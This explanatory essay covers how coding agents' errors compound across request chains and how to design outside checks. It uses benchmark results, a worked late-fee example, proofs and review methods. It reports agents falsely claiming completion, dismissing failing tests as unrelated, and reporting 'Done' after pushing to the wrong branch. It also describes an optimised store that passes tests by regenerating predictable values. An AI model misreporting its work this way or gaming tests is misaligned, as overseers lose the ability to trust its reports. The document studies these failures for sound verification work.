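1. A monthly statement has to show what each customer owes. The agent calls the fee function, gets 249.90 euros for a 245-euro invoice on day 30, and writes a test that expects 249.90.
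2. A reminder letter has to quote the amount owed. Its test compares the letter with the statement.
3. A direct debit has to collect the money. Its test compares the debit with the letter.

All the tests pass, and none of the three later requests gives the agent a reason to reread the contract. A clerk who compares the debit with the letter will find they agree. By the time a customer complains, the error that began in one line of code is also in a statement, a letter and a bank account.

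### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often coding agents build on their own errors. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks the agent to reproduce a change that the developers once made. A model wrote each request's description from the developers' tests, which the agent never sees.

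The agent gets one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, with the code as the previous request left it. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes and submits. A grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Nobody tells the agent the result, and the next request follows even if tests failed. A chain counts as complete if the code passes all the hidden tests after request 20. (Some requests deliberately change earlier behaviour, and the grader then drops the outdated tests.)

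Ten models attempted every chain eight times. They completed 51% of chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. But they succeeded 95% of the time on single requests that started from the developers' own code.

Part of the difference arises because the 95% is measured per request and the 51% per chain. If each of 20 requests independently succeeds 95% of the time, 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains will finish without an error. The actual figure was just under 40%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent made an error and later repaired it. The fall from 95% to 51% could therefore happen even if an error in one request had no effect on the next.

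Within chains, agents completed 66% to 84% of requests. An old failure counts against every later request until someone repairs it, so these rates don't show that errors spread. About 9% of requests introduced a new failure. Another 18% introduced none but left an old one in place.

### Whether errors cause more errors

To test this, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often models succeeded at the next request when they started from different code. Four of the ten models show the pattern:

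| Model | Developers' code | Own code, verified | One earlier request failing | Two failing | Three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers' code, as long as their own code had passed the hidden tests. For every model, the two success rates were within 4 percentage points of each other. This comparison covers only starting points that the agent got right, sometimes after several tries, so it is less informative about the projects agents find hardest.

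The last three columns don't prove that earlier failures caused later ones, because difficult chains would have more failures throughout anyway. In a separate experiment, three models attempted the same request starting from their own code, which had an unnoticed error from the previous request, and from the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the time on its own faulty code and 5.6% on the correct code. The figures were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, though the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Building on an error therefore seems to cause further errors, but some of the gap in the table columns comes from harder requests.

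Most errors also stayed in the code. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again, usually within one or two requests.

One chain came from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers placed on a function, and two of them had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9, handled in a new conversation, asked for a way to combine the three decorators on one function. The agent searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, found that the previous commit had only just added the decorators, and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was its own work on request 8. It rewrote the decorators so that two of them no longer worked alone, ran the 41 visible tests for that part of the program, which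 all passed, and reported that the work was complete. Two hidden tests for request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

### One feature, extended in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of request chains in which every request extends the same feature. It divides each of 73 features from real Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go projects into 2 to 10 stages. Ten agents worked through the stages without being told whether earlier ones had passed. Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed the hidden tests, but only 28.5% of features worked as a whole at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% of first stages passing and 49.3% of features working at the end.

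Compounding could again produce a fall of this size. When all earlier stages had passed, the next one passed about 70% of the time, so all three stages of a feature would pass in 0.627 × 0.70 × 0.70, or 31%, of runs.

The effect of an earlier failure looks much larger than in BOBA-Bench. Code passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed and 22.6% after one that had failed. When the researchers compared runs on the same stage of the same task, the figures were 72.6% and 29.0%. Part of the remaining gap may be due to weaker agents failing more stages, but every agent showed a gap. The researchers also had three models label the failed later stages, and traced 72.9% of these failures at least partly to an error left by an earlier stage.

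Several differences in design probably explain why the two studies' numbers are so far apart:

- **Size of the work.** The median change in FeatureArc involves 426 lines of source code per stage. In BOBA-Bench it involves 73 lines, many of the projects are small, and the hidden tests for a request typically include only two new ones. This would explain why first-stage success was 62.7% in one and single-request success 95% in the other.
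- **Dependence between requests.** Each FeatureArc stage extends the same feature. In BOBA-Bench, only 29% of requests use a function, class or module that the request just before them introduced, so an error often lies outside the code the next request needs.
- **Memory.** A FeatureArc agent keeps one conversation throughout, while a BOBA-Bench agent starts afresh each time.

Memory didn't help agents notice their errors. In FeatureArc, agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. When they did notice it, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases, so detection was the main difficulty.

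Memory may, however, help agents avoid breaking things that work. In 44% of the BOBA-Bench chains that failed, the first failure broke something that had worked before. Among FeatureArc runs where every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour, only 7.3% ended with some of that behaviour broken. These percentages have different denominators, and BOBA-Bench chains are much longer, so memory is only one possible explanation for the difference.

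### Passing the agent's own tests

BOBA-Bench agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the submissions that failed the hidden tests for their request came after a clean run of the agent's own checks. Both studies show how much a passing run should raise confidence in the work:

| Work examined | Correct, all cases | Correct, after a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench submissions | 91.4% | 91.7% |
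| FeatureArc stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| FeatureArc stages that followed a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In each row, a passing self-test raised the chance that the work was correct by at most 2.3 percentage points. Testing may still have improved the code before submission, but the final pass was almost no help in deciding whether to accept the code.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared 300 failed submissions with 300 successful ones, from earlier runs with five models. The odds that the agent's last test run had passed were 1.33 times as high for the failed submissions as for the successful ones. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.91 to 1.98, so they found no significant link between a passing last run and either success or failure. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, the agent's own output had named a test that the submission later failed in grading, and the last mention of that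 test still showed it failing.

In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent called the failure unrelated or already present. It had confirmed this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the starting code.

Stages whose self-tests addressed every acceptance criterion passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the self-tests addressed only some. Stages with full coverage could still fail because a test can address the right requirement but expect the wrong result. Many of the stages that failed despite full coverage also built on an earlier failure that the agent had missed.

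### Reports of completion

In an unattended chain, the next step may have to rely only on the agent's statement that the previous step is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such statements with the database in 9,876 runs of τ2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks.

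In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check whether the problem has been solved. That is a plausible reason for the low rate, but the three sets of tasks differ in other ways, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind. The percentages are shares of failed runs; about 6% of all runs ended in a false claim of success.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, agents based on older models claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported a result. This figure excludes two types of agent that always reported success.

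Judge models did poorly at spotting false claims of success on τ2-bench. Given one run with a false claim and one that had succeeded, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier trained on the wording of runs reached 83% on new tasks, but training it requires enough runs whose outcomes have already been established.

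Smyth and colleagues found that agents often failed to disclose gaps in their reviews of code and documents. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of a review to other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. When a main agent delegates work, it can also pass on another agent's false claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behaviour in Opus 5.

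An agent's report can be false even when the tests are right. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a branch other than the pull request's, which no test of the code could have caught, so the pull request still lacked the changes.

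False claims seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of the sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset. That rate counts only severe cases, and its denominator includes sessions in which the agent succeeded, so it isn't comparable with rates among failures.

### Having another model review the work

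A second agent could review each piece of work before the next request to catch such errors. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 1,090 wrong implementations that the ten models had submitted as complete. They paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could run the code and write their own tests.

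Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Applying the odds rule to these rates gives the confidence that an acceptance would justify if 70% of the work was correct beforehand:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Confidence after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
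| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 71% |

The strict reviewers caught more errors mainly because they rejected more code overall, including correct code. They also accepted more of their own wrong code (68% to 82%) than of other models' wrong code (37% to 52%).

Running tests did not fix the reviews. Reviewers' tests ran the code in at least 94% of cases, but for any one reviewer, at most 13% of the test sets failed the wrong version and passed the correct one.

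These results look worse than those in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, where a separate reviewer raised the share of solved tasks by almost 7 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because BOBA-Bench reviewers saw only errors that the original author had missed, which are probably harder to find than average. They also had to give a verdict, whereas the reviewer in the other study could help by prompting a repair even if many of its acceptances were wrong.

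### One message from outside

The repair experiment used the hidden tests as the outside check. If tests failed after any of the first 19 requests, the agent got that request again in a fresh conversation, with a message that external verification had failed and an instruction to fix the code. The message didn't identify the fault. The agent had one repair attempt before the chain moved to the next request.

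This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test, by 3 to 9 points.

A related experiment tested five models by continuing the original conversation. A single message led to a successful repair in 29% to 45% of cases. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did on verified code, perhaps partly because the errors agents can repair are milder.

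Naming the failed tests worked better than repeating the bare message. It raised GPT-5.6's repair rate after one attempt from 30% to 46%, which took between three and four attempts to reach with the bare message. But the repaired work then needs a new hidden check.

Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms after correct submissions. When one correct submission in ten got a false alarm, the share of completed chains fell by at most 2 percentage points. When half did, most of the gain disappeared. Agents that kept the original conversation broke correct code in about 1.5% of these unnecessary repairs, compared with 3.5% to 11.4% for agents in a fresh conversation, in the runs with complete results. It is therefore better to send an alarm to the conversation that produced the work.

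### Errors in the hidden tests

"Verified" in these studies means the code passed the hidden tests, which can be incomplete in the same ways as the SWE-bench tests. Some of the 95% of single requests that passed were probably wrong in ways nobody tested. Undetected errors in the "verified" code would also make the difference between building on good and bad code look smaller than it is.

The hidden tests may have rejected some acceptable work. Two models reviewed the 4,787 failed requests in BOBA-Bench and attributed 795, about 17%, to a hidden test that was stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No person has yet checked these labels or reviewed the descriptions. But these mismatches can't explain the lenient reviews. Even if 17% of the implementations that failed were fine and Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted about 72% of the rest.

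The hidden tests in FeatureArc may be fairer. One of the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests addressed every criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46, the first failed expectation was stated in the descriptions or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

Both benchmarks cover only programming. The studies of customer service and document review show that agents falsely claim to have completed tasks there too, but they don't measure how an error spreads through later work. A wrong market figure in the first part of a research report could easily affect every later estimate, and there would be no hidden tests to reveal it.

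### Where to put an outside check

The best place for an outside check is after a step that later work will depend on and before that work begins. Checking early also limits how much work someone has to redo. Suppose an error is equally likely at any of 20 steps and each check finds every error made so far. With a single check after step 20, the error is found an average of 9.5 steps after it was made. Checks after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 reduce the average to 2. Real checks miss some errors, so both averages would be higher.

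Spacing checks evenly makes sense only if the steps are equally important. The late-fee function should be checked straight away because the statement, the letter and the debit all use it. The layout of the letter can be checked later, since nothing depends on it.

Each check should cover earlier work as well as the newest step. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures in BOBA-Bench, the agent's output passed every test for the new request and broke only earlier work. In FeatureArc, a quarter of the runs that passed the tests for the last stage failed the tests for the whole feature. Rerunning the earlier outside tests after every change would catch many such failures with little extra work.

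A check is also needed before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending a letter or taking a payment. The checker should examine the result itself rather than the agent's report of it, and compare that result with the original source rather than the previous step. For example, before the first direct debit, a clerk could calculate a few amounts from the invoices and the contract, including one for a customer who is exactly 30 days late.

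## How to give a check information the agent did not supply

A clerk who works out a few late fees from the contract uses information that none of the agent's own checks contained. Other outside sources include a second model, an older program, a bank record and the live billing system. They differ in cost and in the errors they can reveal.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish three gaps through which a wrong program can pass a check:

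- **Evaluation gap:** the program breaks the written requirements and the check misses it. For example, the late-fee function charges on day 30.
- **Requirement gap:** the written requirements differ from what people want. For example, the agent's task gives a fee of 2%, but the contract says 1.5%.
- **Model gap:** the real conditions differ from the assumed ones. For example, the billing system counts days from the invoice date instead of the due date.

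Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI optimiser made one about six times as fast, and it passed every correctness test even though it no longer stored the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them, and nobody had written down the requirement that a store must keep whatever its users put in it.

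More reviewers might examine such a program more thoroughly, but if they all work from the same requirements and test conditions, they add no evidence that those requirements or conditions are right. The options below start with easy ways to narrow the evaluation gap and end with consulting a person who can say what the program is for.

### A fresh session that sees only the rule

The option that takes the least work is to make one short call to the same model in a new session, giving it the contract's wording but not the code or the earlier conversation. The model works out the expected fee for chosen inputs, and ordinary code compares those fees with the function's results. For day 30, the model should return 0, but the function charges 4.90 euros, so the comparison fails.

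Hiding the code from the test writer probably matters more than clearing the conversation before a review. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests caught far more faults when their writer hadn't seen the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a fresh session that saw the finished work but not the original request. The fresh session scored 28.6% on a scale that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

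The new session has the same gaps in knowledge as the old one and may misread the rule in the same way. It also can't detect that someone amended the contract last month.

### A different model

Using a model from another company to check the output costs about the same per call and avoids some errors specific to one model. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general.

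Different models still share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. (Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two models that both give the right answer will then both count as wrong.)

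This agreement weakens a check that accepts any answer matching the checker's own. Suppose the checker also fails half of the questions the agent gets wrong. If its wrong answers match the agent's 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the agent's errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would accept 17%.

The models in that study are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

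Similarity also affects judge models. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it, because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

All nine of their judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

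Three studies allow a comparison between using the same model or product again and switching to a different one. Song had reviewers look for 150 planted errors. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had models search for 95 known security flaws. Ron and colleagues recorded how often two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Measure | Same model or product | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found by two reviews (Song) | 42.7% | 56.7% |
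| Security flaws found by four scans (HoF-Bench) | 65 | 68 |
| Pairs of faulty programs with identical failures (Ron and colleagues) | 65% | 55% |

The gain in the first row is the largest but the least certain. The second reviewer, GPT-5.4, may simply have been better than the first, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A small model from a different company did no better than the original model. Song also couldn't check the same-model records against raw output and used automatic matching to decide which errors a review had found.

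The same data give a rough measure of how independent the two models' misses were. One model missed 63% of the planted errors and the other missed 57%, so both would have missed 36% if their misses had been unrelated. They both missed 43%, a correlation of about 0.3. Using a different model therefore seems to add some independence, but much less than is needed to justify multiplying the two miss rates.

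Switching models does not help when none of them know the relevant fact. Zietsman ran a third experiment with four reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic models. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed the swap in all five runs, while the other three reviewers never did, and Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed an error in a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every run.

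Letting reviewers influence one another can make shared errors worse. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had one agent write code and four others review it over five rounds. Security flaws became up to 50% less common overall. But among programs that the reviewers considered fit for use, certain flaws, such as links that can redirect a user to a malicious site, became more common with each round. Having a different model review the code didn't prevent this. Collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others' seems sensible, although the study didn't test this.

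A second model checking the late fee would probably catch a careless reading of "more than 30 days". But if the trade has an unwritten custom for counting the days, both models may calculate the same wrong fee.

### Properties that any correct answer must have

A check can also use a *property*, a statement that must be true of every correct answer, so nobody has to work out the answers one by one. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Metamorphic testing, a related method, checks how the output changes when the input changes. The late fee has several such properties:

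1. The fee is never negative.
2. Paying later never lowers the fee.
3. Doubling the invoice doubles the fee, to within a cent.
4. A payment up to and including 30 days late carries no fee.

The faulty function satisfies the first three for every input. Only the fourth can expose the error, because it contains the limit from the contract, but the test has to try day 30. If the software picks days at random from 0 to 365, the chance of including day 30 is only 24% in 100 tests and 94% in 1,000. The tester should therefore add days 29, 30 and 31 by hand.

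Good properties take thought to write but almost no effort to run. They work especially well where something must balance. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking, relies on conservation invariants, rules that a quantity such as the total amount of money must stay the same. A similar rule for billing might be that the fees charged must equal the fees in the accounts. That would catch a lost payment but not the wrong charge of 4.90 euros on day 30, because it appears in both totals.

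### A trusted program to compare with

If a trusted program already does the same job, a tester can use differential testing, which means running both programs on the same inputs and examining every difference in their outputs. A company that has charged late fees for years could run last year's payments through its old billing program and the new function. If the old program is right, every payment made exactly 30 days late will show up as a difference.

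The main difficulties are keeping the old program running and sorting intended changes from errors. If whoever wrote the old program misread the contract the same way, the two programs will agree on day 30 and the error will pass. The trusted program therefore needs its own check. Ron and colleagues, for example, ran 82 tests on their reference program before using it to judge the others.

Comparing a new program with an old one works best when the old program defines what is correct. Hobbyists now use AI agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that this work suits agents because software can automatically check the result against the original. The aim is to reproduce the game, bugs included, so nobody has to decide what it should have done. The comparison is weaker evidence for the billing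 company, which wants correct fees, because the old program only shows what the company used to charge.

### What agents do when told to use these methods

Naming a method in the prompt does little. In September 2026, Luu's *agentic testing* reported an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for Zstd, a data-compression format with a published specification. Luu compared 26 prompts. One had no extra instructions, and the others named a testing method, a library or a proof tool, or made a general request such as "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and scored the programs with hidden tests.

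No prompt did far better than the rest, and the one with no extra instructions did well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher still, which Luu puts down to chance. The agents' work shows why the named methods added so little:

| Instruction | What agents did, out of 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | No run built two full programs. Agents that wrote a part twice repeated the same bug. |
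| QuickCheck, a property-testing library | 63 runs checked only one property. |
| Fuzzing, or testing with random inputs | Most inputs were invalid, so the program rejected them. Ten runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs. |
| Verus, a proof tool | Agents proved facts about parts that were unlikely to fail, and some proofs only restated their assumptions. |
| Audit the code afterwards | 151 runs reported a problem and changed something, but agents often repeated their original mistake in the audit. |

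Agents often identified where the risk was. One common bug reversed the order of the bits in a stream. In one run, an agent anticipated this bug but tested for it with a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, so the faulty program passed. Testing the late fee only at 45 days has the same weakness.

A later version of Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reports similar results from 40 runs per prompt on an email protocol. The experiment is weak evidence about the methods, because the agents hardly used them. Luu's own short instructions scored highest. They asked agents to list likely mistakes and then choose inputs that give different results in the right and wrong versions. But agents ignored parts of them, and Luu advises against relying on the ranking.

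For the late fee, a better instruction than "use property-based testing" would therefore give the agent the contract clause, state that payments up to and including day 30 carry no fee, and require tests at 29, 30 and 31 days for many different amounts.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

A proof can cover every input, including those no test tries. Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs that a computer can check. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an expression that must have that type. A small program called the kernel checks that it does. The result is the same whether a professor or a model wrote the proof. An agent can also retry many times without making a pass less reliable, because a sound kernel rejects every invalid proof.

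Here is the faulty late-fee function in Lean, with amounts in cents, followed by a theorem about it:

```
def lateFee (cents days : Nat) : Nat :=
  if days ≥ 30 then cents * 2 / 100 else 0

theorem no_early_fee (cents days : Nat) (h : days < 30) :
    lateFee cents days = 0
```

The theorem states that the fee is zero for every amount and every number of days below 30. It is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the function still overcharges on day 30. The contract requires `days ≤ 30`, and with that condition the theorem is false and has no valid proof. Lean cannot determine which of the two statements the company meant.

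On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A mathematician therefore doesn't have to trust either company or follow every step, but someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement to confirm that they express VP ≠ VNP.

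That reading is harder when the definitions are a large part of the problem. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but experts have to judge whether the definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

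The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Proof checkers don't test whether earlier work is credited. The proof also doesn't cover the "mass gap", the other half of the prize problem, which was still open in late November.

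Krentsel and colleagues argue that proofs are conclusive in mathematics because the formal system is what mathematicians are studying. But software has to meet people's needs in a changing world, and a proof of a misstated requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". A proof may also cover something other than the program that runs. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, for instance, the proofs cover the specification, and nobody proved that the AI-written code follows it.

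One way to check a formal statement is to have a model translate it back into ordinary language. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. The tool therefore has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare that translation with the requirement. For the late fee, the first model should write "no fee for fewer than 30 days", and the second could then flag that day 30 is missing.

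People can also do this, but it takes time. For *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for Rust programs, two specialists spent more than 30 hours judging whether specifications that had passed verification were complete.

### An outside record

Everything so far assumes that the 2% in the agent's task is correct. To check that figure, a program rather than the agent can fetch the rate and the day limit from the company's contract records and compare them with the values in the code. This takes little work if the records are in order, but a lot if someone first has to find and enter hundreds of contracts.

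A lookup can also catch errors that a different model may miss. The medical coding rule that all four of Zietsman's reviewers missed is in published guidelines, so anyone who consulted those guidelines could have found the error.

The record a check relies on may be wrong, as with the supplier register for invoices. Krentsel and colleagues mention that coding agents often call software packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. A check that only tests whether the package exists then passes, and the program installs the attacker's code. Comparing the package with a company-approved list would be safer. Similarly, a contract lookup should confirm that the contract is current and belongs to the right customer.

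### The result in the real setting

A function that follows the contract can still charge the wrong fee if another program gives it the wrong input. Suppose invoices are due after 30 days, and the billing system sends the function the number of days since the invoice date instead of the number of days overdue. A customer who pays one day late, on day 31, would then owe 4.90 euros. No test of the function alone can find this error, because the fault is in the connection between the two programs.

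The simplest remedy is to run the whole system and look at the result. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that having agents try out their finished code often reveals problems that automated tests missed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend increasing exposure in stages. For the late fee, these could be:

1. Run last year's payments through the new system.
2. Let it calculate fees for current invoices while clerks do the real billing, and compare the two.
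3. Charge a small group of customers, with a tested way to reverse the charges.
4. Extend it gradually to everyone.

This takes weeks instead of minutes, and rare cases may not come up. If one payment in 200 arrives exactly 30 days late, a trial with 100 payments has only a 39% chance of including one. Waiting for complaints is also unreliable, because customers who pay too little have no reason to complain.

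Assumptions about the test environment need checking as well. In three of 141,006 security-test runs that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations, although they had been told that they had no internet access. Someone had misconfigured the environment, and an attempt to connect to the internet from inside it before the tests began could have revealed the mistake.

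### A person who knows the purpose

Only someone with authority over the billing can decide what the company wants. That person may never have put all of it into words, and Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state a general rule. It therefore helps to ask the owner of the late-fee rule what these customers should pay:

- One paid 31 days late because day 30 was a public holiday.
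- One paid 40 days late but had disputed part of the invoice.
- One paid a 50,000-euro invoice 31 days late, which would mean a fee of 1,000 euros.

The owner should answer before seeing what the function would charge, so that its figure doesn't influence the answer. If the owner's answers differ from the function's results, the contract or the written rule may need to change as well as the code.

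People also find some errors that models miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best review agent caught 71.9% of the bugs in a set of changes to GitHub projects, and human reviewers caught partly different ones. In the company's internal code, fewer bugs were visible in the change itself, and finding bugs took more knowledge of the field or evidence from running the program.

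A knowledgeable person's time is usually the scarcest resource, so it makes sense to save it for ambiguous rules and for actions that are costly or hard to undo. But someone who sees only rare and difficult cases may lose the practice needed to judge them, so that person should also see a few routine ones. People can also overlook cases or disagree with each other. For example, the sales department may want to waive a fee that the accounts department insists on.

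Krentsel and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to reversible actions when nobody with authority is available. The billing program could put the 1,000-euro fee on a draft statement and wait for the owner's decision before collecting it.

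## How to measure a check before relying on it

A company can reserve people's time for the hard cases only if it knows how often its automatic checks accept wrong work. To find out, it needs outputs whose correctness someone has already established in another way. The procedure is the same for a schema, a test suite or a judge model:

1. Collect some outputs known to be right and some known to be wrong.
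2. Run the check on all of them, exactly as it will run in use.
3. Calculate the share of wrong outputs that pass (the false acceptance rate) and the share of right outputs that fail (the false rejection rate).

### What 60 seeded faults can show

Suppose a tester makes 60 copies of a correct billing program, puts a different fault into each, and runs the test suite on them. The suite passes 18 of the 60, so the estimated false acceptance rate is 30%. Another 60 faults would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% range of about 20% to 43%. If 70% of outputs are correct and correct ones always pass, the odds rule gives an 84% to 92% chance that a passing output is correct.

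If the suite had missed none of the 60 faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, because a suite with that miss rate would catch 60 in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after *n* faults without a miss is 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss.

These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Ten programs that all charge the late fee a day early give the tester little more information than one. If the tester adds tests for the 18 missed faults, the suite will catch all 60, but its new false acceptance rate will be unknown until someone runs it on new faults.

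Measuring a test suite's false rejection rate, the share of correct programs it fails, requires correct programs with different implementations, because a suite tied to one implementation would pass every copy of it. If the suite fails 2 of 40 such programs, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%.

### Faults like the agent's own

A miss rate measured on seeded faults applies to the agent's work only if the agent makes similar errors in similar proportions. Suppose a test suite misses 5% of typing slips and 60% of misread rules. If half of the seeded faults are slips and half are misreadings, the measured miss rate is 32.5%. But if 80% of the agent's real errors are misreadings and the rest are slips, the suite will miss 49% of the agent's errors.

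The best source of realistic faults is the agent's past errors. Anthropic's guide to testing agents suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. This sample is biased because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. To find the others, someone has to compare a random sample of accepted outputs with the source.

Whoever labels the outputs as right or wrong must not share the agent's misunderstanding. Suppose 60 of the agent's outputs are wrong and the check passes 18 of them. The agent's own model then labels the outputs, misreads a rule the same way the agent did, and marks 15 of those 18 as correct. The check appears to have passed only 3 of 45 wrong outputs, or 7% instead of 30%, because the 15 errors that both the check and the labeller missed are not counted as wrong.

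Seeded faults avoid most of this problem because the tester knows what was changed, but the original has to be right and the change has to make it wrong. For example, replacing `days_late > 30` with `days_late >= 31` doesn't affect the result if days are whole numbers.

### Mutation scores and coverage

Mutation testing automates the seeding of errors. A tool makes many small changes to a program, each producing a separate version called a mutant, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

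Line coverage is simpler to measure. It is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so it requires tests in which `days_late > 30` is true and others in which it is false.

Take a correct late-fee function with three mutants. One changes `>` to `>=`, one changes the rate from 0.02 to 0.03, and one returns 1 instead of 0 when no fee is due. For an invoice of 245 euros:

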